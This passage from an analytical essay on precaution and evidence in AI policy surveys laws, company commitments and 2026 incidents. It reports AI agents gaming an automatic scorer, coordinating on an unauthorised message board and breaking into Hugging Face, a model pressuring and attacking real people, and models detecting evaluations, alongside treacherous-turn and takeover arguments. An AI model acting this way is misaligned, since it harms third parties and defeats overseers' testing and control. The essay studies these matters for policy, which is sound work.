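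Critics reply that nothing was ready to approve for much of that time. The rice of 2000 contained very little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Stone and Glover (*Disembedding Grain*, 2017) point out that breeders in the Philippines then struggled to produce plants that yielded as well as ordinary rice. Children could also get vitamin A from capsules, fortified food or a more varied diet, though these did not reach everyone.

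Supporters answer that regulation slowed the breeding by restricting field trials. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the delay it caused, so the full 1.4 million years cannot be attributed to precaution. Precaution's role became clearer after July 2021, when the Philippines approved the rice for commercial planting. In April 2024 an appeals court there revoked the permit, citing conflicting scientific views about the rice's safety. By then the rice existed and regulators had judged it safe, so precaution was directly responsible for the further delay.

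Hansen and Tickner do not count nuclear power or genetically modified crops among the four confirmed false alarms. They list genetically modified organisms as unresolved and say that critics of the nuclear halt took too narrow a view of the risk. Both verdicts follow from their definition of a false alarm, which depends on whether the feared hazard was real. A count based on that definition leaves out precautions against real but small hazards, which can cost far more than they save.

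## The dispute over evidence in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful AI models take precautions against disasters. He wanted practices "rooted in science and fact", though he also said the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. The bill's supporters worried mainly about future models, for which nobody could yet have had such evidence.

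### The evidence dilemma

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, asked scientists for a shared assessment of what was known. The latest edition of that assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

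In the rule for acting early, K is the added burden of entrenched measures, and f × L is the loss from waiting if the hazard is real. Bengio and colleagues also give reasons to expect a long wait. Researchers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release poorly predict how it will behave in use. Developers know which safety problems arose during training and how a model performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to competitors that don't. Major laws usually take years to pass, during which the best models keep improving from month to month.

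The evidence is stronger for some hazards than others. Researchers have documented many cases of AI-assisted fraud and fake intimate images but do not know how common these are. For hazards from more capable future models, they rely on laboratory experiments, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and people who accept their account of the dilemma disagree about what to do.

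### Acting on demonstrated harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that this slow pace will leave time to find and correct problems. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm.

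Narayanan and Kapoor had already challenged forecasts of human extinction from AI in their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check their record on a kind of event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think putting a number on such a judgement makes speculation look like measurement. Even the physicists who assessed particle colliders had a firmer basis for their estimates, since they could combine well-tested theory with a count of natural collisions.

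Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an extinction risk, it may be too late. They reply that governments have to set priorities, and point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion either. In May 2026 they restated their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but think that restricting an activity needs a stronger justification when the harm is only anticipated, and a still stronger one when a less restrictive alternative, such as investing in resilience, could address the same risk.

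Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defended using probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who has repeatedly been right about AI progress. This is a good reason to publish forecasts about the next year or two, but a weaker one for forecasts of extinction, since someone who predicts test scores well may have no special insight into a catastrophe.

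But a government that decides against a precaution is acting as if p × f × L were smaller than C, so it is assuming something about p even if it refuses to give a value. President Ford's officials also acted on an unstated probability in 1976, when they called the chance of a swine flu pandemic unknown.

How much the unreliability of the estimates matters depends on the cost of the measure. Suppose serious estimates of p range from 0.1% to 10%, the total harm L is 1,000, and nobody could prevent any of it later (f = 1). A precaution that costs 20 and prevents all the harm is worth taking only if p is above 2%, which is within the range, so the estimates don't settle whether to take it. A measure that costs 0.05 and prevents a tenth of the harm is worth taking if p is above 0.05%, which is below the whole range. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against expensive restrictions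 than against low-cost measures.

### When a demand for proof causes delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers mostly study what is easy to measure.

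Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in February 2023. It could do them no direct harm, and Microsoft corrected the fault but never published a report on the cause. They also point out that a record without accidents can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

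Casper and colleagues then compare current arguments about AI with older ones about tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They print both passages beside an extract from Lofgren's letter and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the company's campaign. Green wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

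Casper and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest in AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article did not list these ties. It later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Readers should have known about the ties, but they do not refute the article, which called for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy".

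### How well the tobacco and fossil fuel cases fit

Smokers had been dying of lung cancer for decades before the 1965 hearing. Large studies had linked the disease to cigarettes in 1950, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused it in men. The doctor who asked Congress to wait was therefore disputing evidence of harm that had already happened. In the AI dispute, by contrast, both sides accept that no AI system has yet caused mass casualties.

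Fossil fuels are a closer match, because scientists predicted warming from the physics of carbon dioxide before they could detect it. Oil companies' researchers made similar predictions, while the companies stressed uncertainty in public. But those predictions rested on a well-understood mechanism that outsiders could test. Arguments that a future AI system might escape human control have no comparably established theory behind them.

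Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right, so the comparison cannot show that demanding more evidence is usually a mistake. Russell Alexander asked for evidence before the government vaccinated 200 million Americans against swine flu, and he turned out to be right. An industry's motives are a reason to check its arguments, but they do not make the hazard more likely to be real.

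Leaded petrol is a better precedent than tobacco or fossil fuels for a hazard that nobody has observed. Under the Kehoe rule, the companies that sold leaded petrol paid for most of the research that might have shown harm. AI developers also control much of the evidence about their products, although independent researchers have far more access to AI models than anyone outside the industry had to data on lead.

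Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the history of tobacco and argue that it supports them, since regulators should have acted once the harm was clear. Casper and colleagues could answer that the absence of demonstrated harm means little if the companies decide what to demonstrate. That answer justifies making developers disclose more, but does not by itself justify banning a model. Casper and colleagues largely agree, since they accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone some kinds of regulation.

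### Rules that produce the missing evidence

Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do with AI, which they call substantive, from process rules about how developers work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. They argue that scientific uncertainty can count against a ban but is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules reduce the uncertainty. They list 15 goals that would not require governments to decide first which hazards are real:

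| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | A government institute to study AI risks and evaluate systems |
| Make developers keep records | Registration of advanced models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
| Let others use the records | Redacted versions for the public and full ones for the authorities; power for courts to compare a developer's records with those of its competitors |
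| Bring problems to light | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

Records matter partly because courts can use them. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since an opponent could produce the document at trial. If every developer had to keep such records, a company could no longer protect itself by writing nothing down, and one that took fewer precautions than its competitors would find its conduct harder to defend.

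By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom each fully met only one, by having a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions examined let courts compare developers' records in the way the researchers proposed.

Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. This reply is less reassuring for smaller firms, so some proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of money or computing power. Such thresholds are imperfect because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. The second objection is that disclosure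 would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people that stricter rules were necessary.

Many researchers who want a high standard of proof for restrictions also want governments to help produce the evidence. Their proposals include outside testing before release, monitoring of harm afterwards, and legal protection for independent researchers, who can break a company's terms of service when they look for ways around a model's safeguards. In June 2025, an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto also recommended more transparency and independent scrutiny, drawing on the history of tobacco, energy and the early internet. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asked governments to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers.

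In the rule for acting early, these measures have a low C, and they can reduce f by producing evidence sooner. That makes them easier to defend than a ban or waiting. But nobody can report a hazard that gives no sign before it does harm, and published documents may reassure people more than they should. Someone must also be ready to act on the findings.

### If-then commitments

One way to connect evidence with action is to decide in advance which finding would trigger which step, as Neustadt and Fineberg thought Ford should have done with the swine flu vaccine. In AI, Bengio and colleagues call a promise to act this way an "if-then commitment". For example, a company may promise that if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will strengthen security and monitor the model's use.

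People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic gives up little by agreeing to act on a condition he expects never to be met, and someone more worried gets a promise of action before any disaster.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of which contain such commitments. These examples come from the versions that Bengio and colleagues reviewed:

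| Company | If a model... | Then the company will... |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | could open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm | halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard |
| Anthropic | substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse | apply stricter standards for security, release or both |
| Meta | reaches the "high" risk level | not release it |
| Meta | reaches the "critical" risk level | stop development |
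| Amazon | reaches a critical capability threshold | not release it publicly without appropriate safeguards |

Developers have kept some of these promises. In 2025 several companies announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards. This reversed the Kehoe rule, because the companies took a precaution when they could not show that the model was safe enough without it.

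Companies have loosened other promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that a pause by one company would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. That may be true, but it makes such promises least reliable when competition is fiercest. Companies also have legitimate reasons to revise their frameworks, since a threshold that seemed sensible two years ago may measure the wrong thing.

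Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies keep their commitments. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, there is no standard external audit, and the company usually decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

On 3 December 2026, the chairs of the White House AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also accepted January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is not binding, according to a news report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*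 (2026), so a company could miss a deadline without breaking the law.

### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less after the dispute over SB 1047. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it was due to take effect at the start of 2027. Both laws mainly produce evidence and leave developers to decide which risks to accept.

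The definition of an incident determines how early that evidence arrives. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with a federal draft from 2026. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it has caused harm, such as a death or an injury, with an exception for a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. The federal draft did not require actual harm, but it left out this kind of deception. If a hazard might be irreversible, regulators need reports of both near misses and attempts to evade control.

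The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of general-purpose models to follow rules on transparency and copyright, and those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice explains how to comply, and by December 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. The European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to say whether the new laws in Europe and California had reduced any risk.

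*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. People who disagree about the risk of extinction can still support this requirement, because the frameworks are also useful for studying ordinary misuse.

### The bills before Congress

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration dismissed most concerns about national security risks from AI and tried to override state safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable change in its position to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials thus changed their position in response to a demonstrated capability, after predictions had failed to persuade them.

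In June 2026 members of Congress circulated the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. It could have overridden three state laws on developers of advanced models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In July its main sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, this bill would still have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

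By 4 December 2026 there were three serious proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
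| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three would go beyond collecting evidence by letting the government stop a release before the model had hurt anyone. The government would normally base that decision on test results, which may satisfy some people who reject precaution based on theory alone. The MONITOR Act would also shift the burden of proof to developers, who would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies most strongly to licensing, which can delay many useful models for each dangerous one it stops, and nobody knows the ratio.

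The SAFE AI Act is the most precautionary of the three bills and the only one with a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with AI systems that improve themselves. The regulator could make companies keep a specified level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

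The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028. Until then, the government could order a company to stop, but it might still depend on that company for the information that would justify the order.

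## Whether evidence of AI hazards can arrive in time

Laws and company promises that tie precautions to test results can work only if the tests reveal a hazard before it does serious harm. Some researchers doubt that tests will reveal in time that humans could lose control of a very capable AI system. They worry that such a system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

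### Why the evidence might come too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers adjust billions of numbers until a model scores well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, the model can end up with aims that nobody chose. Developers can find and correct such mistakes while a system is too weak to overpower people, but once it is strong enough, a single remaining mistake could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

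Testing an AI system before deployment helps only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. A capable system may understand that its developers will retrain it if it misbehaves, so whatever its aims are, it has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called misbehaving after that point a "treacherous turn". If AI systems did this, years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety.

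Paul Christiano gave a less absolute version of the argument in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would run the world and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He told an interviewer that the risk for the next year alone was nearer 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These estimates are personal judgements that he did not derive from a calculation.

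Christiano's reasons concern timing more than any particular number. He thinks AI could go from moderate effects to "superhuman" ability within a few months, partly because AI systems would do much of the research on their successors. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his further warning that a system resisting control could play governments, companies and the public against one another, so that people would not know whom to blame or what to shut down. He therefore wanted developers to pause the training of larger models immediately, until they and governments had built the means to slow down later.

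### The case that smaller failures come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano gave one of the best arguments against expecting a sudden catastrophe. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous effect, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Replying to Yudkowsky in 2022, he agreed that people might get only one attempt at controlling a system powerful enough to take over, but argued that they could learn something useful from experiments and failures before then.

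Much of the dispute is about whether lessons from weaker AI systems will apply to stronger ones. A ship's first voyage may be its only chance to survive a great storm, but its builders can learn from smaller ships in smaller storms. Those lessons apply if the same faults cause trouble at both sizes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the important faults to appear only in AI systems that can outwit their developers, and they think a remedy that works on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.

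Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, also distinguish between what a system can do and what people allow it to do. A model that is good at planning has no power over a bank or an electricity grid until somebody connects it to one, and organisations are slow to do that where mistakes have serious consequences. On this view, many failures should be visible in unimportant settings before anyone trusts AI with important ones. The argument is weaker for a system that can gain access nobody gave it.

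### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents cheated, and in doing so they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models, describes the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarises the main findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

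OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It is strong evidence that current models can pursue a high score against their developer's wishes, cooperate on a large scale and escape the barriers around them. It is much weaker evidence that they seek power for its own sake. Their task in the evaluation was to hack something, and the investigators found that the models rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But pursuing high scores could be dangerous in a more capable system, because the surest way to get one might be to control whoever does the scoring.

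The investigation also had a narrow scope. Nearly all its data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked. It therefore remains unclear whether the company could have stopped the attack earlier, which matters for judging how much warning a developer would have of something worse.

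A second incident happened the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of how the model invented a supporter to pressure the person in its way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were not real. The model also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, so the fault was not unique to Anthropic's training.

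Four other incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. A model may reasonably attack what it takes to be a practice target. According to a list of criticisms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company first told Congress that the faulty set-up, rather than misaligned goals, was the best explanation, and later retreated from that statement.

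Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records, and disclosed them on 30 July. The fourth dated from January, but nobody noticed the evidence for seven months, until staff were collecting records in August to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. This search found nothing else as serious. With this many records, developers depend on AI models to find misbehaviour by other AI models.

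Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that the break-in was "exactly what has been predicted". People who fear misalignment had long predicted that capable systems would cheat, acquire access and cooperate. But the break-in also fits the prediction, made by those who expect gradual progress, that small failures would precede large ones. It is good evidence against the view that misalignment is purely hypothetical, but weaker evidence about whether a catastrophe would also come with a warning.

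### Low risk because of limited ability

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its own models to be "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that the company had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic listed several limitations of its assessment, including that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow and that models might notice tests more often than the company believed.

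Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or successful training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

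METR's agreement that the risk is low depends on limits to the models' capabilities that developers are working hard to remove. It is therefore reassuring about the models of July 2026 but provides little evidence about those of 2027. Similarly, a bank that is safe because none of its staff can open the vault, rather than because they are honest, loses that protection once one of them learns how. METR had also cited limited capabilities in October 2025, when it agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

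If AI is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, developers need to know when those limits are about to disappear. One warning sign would be AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the risk of catastrophe from the July models low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The commentary on the security blog adds that the company's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to distinguish between its strongest models.

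### Models that notice tests

UK AISI reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure accompanies *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in which AISI argues that people are losing some of the means of tracking what AI agents do. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of these means were weakening faster than the team had expected.

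A model can notice that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

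A calculation shows why the missing information matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that a test would expose them nine times out of ten if the model did not notice it. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes. After a pass, the chance of dangerous aims falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

Now suppose that a dangerous model notices the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The test then exposes it in only 0.04 × 0.9 = 3.6% of cases, and after a pass the chance of dangerous aims is

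(0.1 × 0.964) ÷ (0.1 × 0.964 + 0.9) ≈ 9.7%.

In the worst case, a test result that would otherwise be very reassuring is almost worthless because the model may have noticed the test. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 hides anything, and if a model behaves the same whether or not it notices a test, the result is as reassuring as it first seemed. Researchers therefore need to measure how much noticing a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as whether the model notices.

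Some evidence from 2026 counts against the worst case. Mythos 5 attacked people in AISI's test while treating them in its reasoning as part of a simulation, so awareness of being tested seems here to have encouraged bad behaviour rather than concealed it. A system that was carefully hiding its aims would hardly have done this. Later Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the test, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret. METR (2026) had raised the same difficulty in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

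### Two people who differ only on f

Under the rule for acting early, a precaution is worth taking now if p × f × L exceeds C, where f is the unavoidable share of the harm.

Two hypothetical advisers are deciding whether to recommend a pause in training larger models. They agree that the hazard has a 5% chance of being real (p), that it would do 1,000 units of harm if real (L), and that the pause would prevent this harm at a cost of 15 units (C). They disagree about the chance that evidence would arrive too late (f). The first expects abilities to jump within months and tests to miss the danger, so she puts f at 0.8. The second expects years of smaller failures and puts it at 0.1.

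| | f | Average harm from waiting | Cost of the pause | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 0.8 | 40 | 15 | Pause now |
| Second adviser | 0.1 | 5 | 15 | Wait |

They would agree on the pause only if f were above 0.3. They already agree about whether misalignment is possible, so they need evidence about how suddenly abilities appear and whether tests detect dangerous ones.

The second adviser may be too confident for another reason. A takeover would be all or nothing, so someone who waits escapes it only if a clear warning arrives in time and people then act on it. Strictly, f counts only harm that nobody could prevent, but a person deciding today should also allow for the chance that people could act and do not. If w is the chance of a timely warning and a is the chance of an adequate response to it, then

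f = 1 − w × a.

The second adviser gets an f of 0.1 by assuming that w is 0.9 and that people are certain to respond adequately. If they would do so only half the time, f rises to 0.55 and the average harm from waiting to 27.5, so she should recommend the pause too. With w at 0.9, waiting is right only if the chance of an adequate response is at least 78%.

This helps explain how Christiano could expect early failures in 2022 and call for an immediate slowdown in 2026. In his first lecture he said that the field had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". His main doubt now is whether anyone would respond in time. He said "our brakes are not good enough". A slowdown that gave governments and companies better brakes would raise a, making it safer to wait for evidence later.

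The break-in at Hugging Face affects both p and f. Suppose it persuades the first adviser that misalignment is twice as likely to be a real hazard as she thought, raising p to 10%, but also that failures give earlier warning, lowering f to 0.4. The average harm from waiting is still 40. One incident can therefore make a person more worried about AI without making her more inclined to act at once. People who consider only p or only f will call the incident proof of danger or proof that trial and error works, respectively.

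People also disagree about p and C. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds such a system with present methods. At a p of 95%, the pause in the example would be justified even if f were only 1.6%, so the timing of the evidence would hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can give a useful value for p, and they think C is higher than supporters of a pause admit. The example also assumes that the pause works. If it removed only a tenth of the danger, because developers elsewhere carried on or researchers made little use of the time, it would lose more than it saved even on the first adviser's figures (15 against 4).

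### Comparing AI with the earlier cases

In earlier disputes, people learned about a hazard in time when it had certain features, which the table compares. A natural experiment here means a test that has already occurred in nature or history without anyone arranging it.

| Case | Specified mechanism | Safe advance tests | Natural experiments | Cheap substitutes | Independent control of the evidence |
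|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Known poison, but small doses not understood | Possible, but poorly done | Old polar ice, studied decades later | Probably, alcohol | No |
| Igniting the air | Yes, with calculated rates | Partial | Stars | No | No, secret |
| Recombinant DNA | A chain of guesses | Yes, in mice | Gut bacteria exposed to foreign DNA | A short delay | Partly |
| CFCs | Yes, with measured rates | Yes, for the chemistry | None before the ozone hole | Yes, for sprays | Yes |
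| Swine flu | Yes, but severity unknown | Weak | A southern winter without outbreaks | A stockpile | Partly |
| Year 2000 bug | Yes | Yes | Organisations that made few repairs | Repair after failure, for minor equipment | Partly |
| Colliders | Yes, but speculative | No | Cosmic rays | A delay | No |
| Loss of control over AI | Partly | Yes, but models may notice | None for systems that outperform people | Existing models | Partly |

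#### Mechanism

Researchers can describe how an AI system might escape control. Training rewards high scores, a model learns to get them in ways its developers did not intend, and a more capable model learns to gain control over people or computers because that helps it score higher. The incidents of 2026 support the first two steps. Nobody has observed a system capable of the third, and no theory predicts the rate at which one step leads to the next.

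The physicist Max Tegmark had earlier criticised the safety case for colliders, but he wants AI developers to follow the example of the physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 2025 he urged developers to calculate a "Compton constant", the chance that people will lose control of a very advanced system, and put his own estimate above 90%. He and three students had modelled how well a weaker AI system could supervise a stronger one, using four games of deception and debate. When the gap in ability was large, the supervisor won about half the time in the game where it did best, and far less often in the other three.

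The parallel is useful for demanding that developers show their reasoning before they proceed, but it fails as a method of calculating the risk. The wartime physicists could assume the fastest reaction that theory allowed and still find that the air would cool. AI researchers have no comparable upper limit on what a system might do, and success in a game is a poor guide to success in a real data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts applies equally to Tegmark's estimate and to a confident estimate that the danger is tiny.

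#### Tests and natural experiments

Developers can test AI models repeatedly and in isolation before release, which nobody could do with a black hole. But these tests are less informative than setting a computer's clock forward to 2000, because an AI model, unlike a clock, may detect that it is being tested, and because July's agents did not stay isolated.

Nature provides little evidence about AI hazards. Cosmic rays had already caused collisions like those in particle colliders many times, but no record exists of societies that built machines more capable than themselves. Hinton observed in Toronto that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. That is a reason for concern, but a weak one, because animals in nature were not designed to be controlled and then tested. Differences between companies provide better evidence. If one developer's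 training produces fewer failures than another's, researchers can study why, although only for models of present ability.

#### Substitutes and the Asilomar precedent

Christiano proposed that people keep using existing models but not train larger ones, which is the closest thing to a substitute that sacrifices little. People would keep most of the present benefits and give up or delay those of later models. A company or country acting alone would also fall behind. Christiano thinks one of the most dangerous situations would arise if the United States decided that development was unsafe after an adversary had already obtained the technology.

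Campaigners for a pause have often pointed to the biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped found, held an AI conference at Asilomar in 2017. In a 2023 open letter that cited the principles adopted there, it asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Thousands of people signed, but no leading developer stopped.

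Grace found Asilomar a poor precedent for preparing for a distant danger because the biologists faced an immediate one. Some researchers now speak of AI risk within a year, so that difference has shrunk, but the incentives now differ more. The biologists gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months, and few had money at stake. AI developers would be giving up their main product while competitors worked on theirs, so a voluntary pause is much harder to start and maintain.

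#### Who controls the evidence

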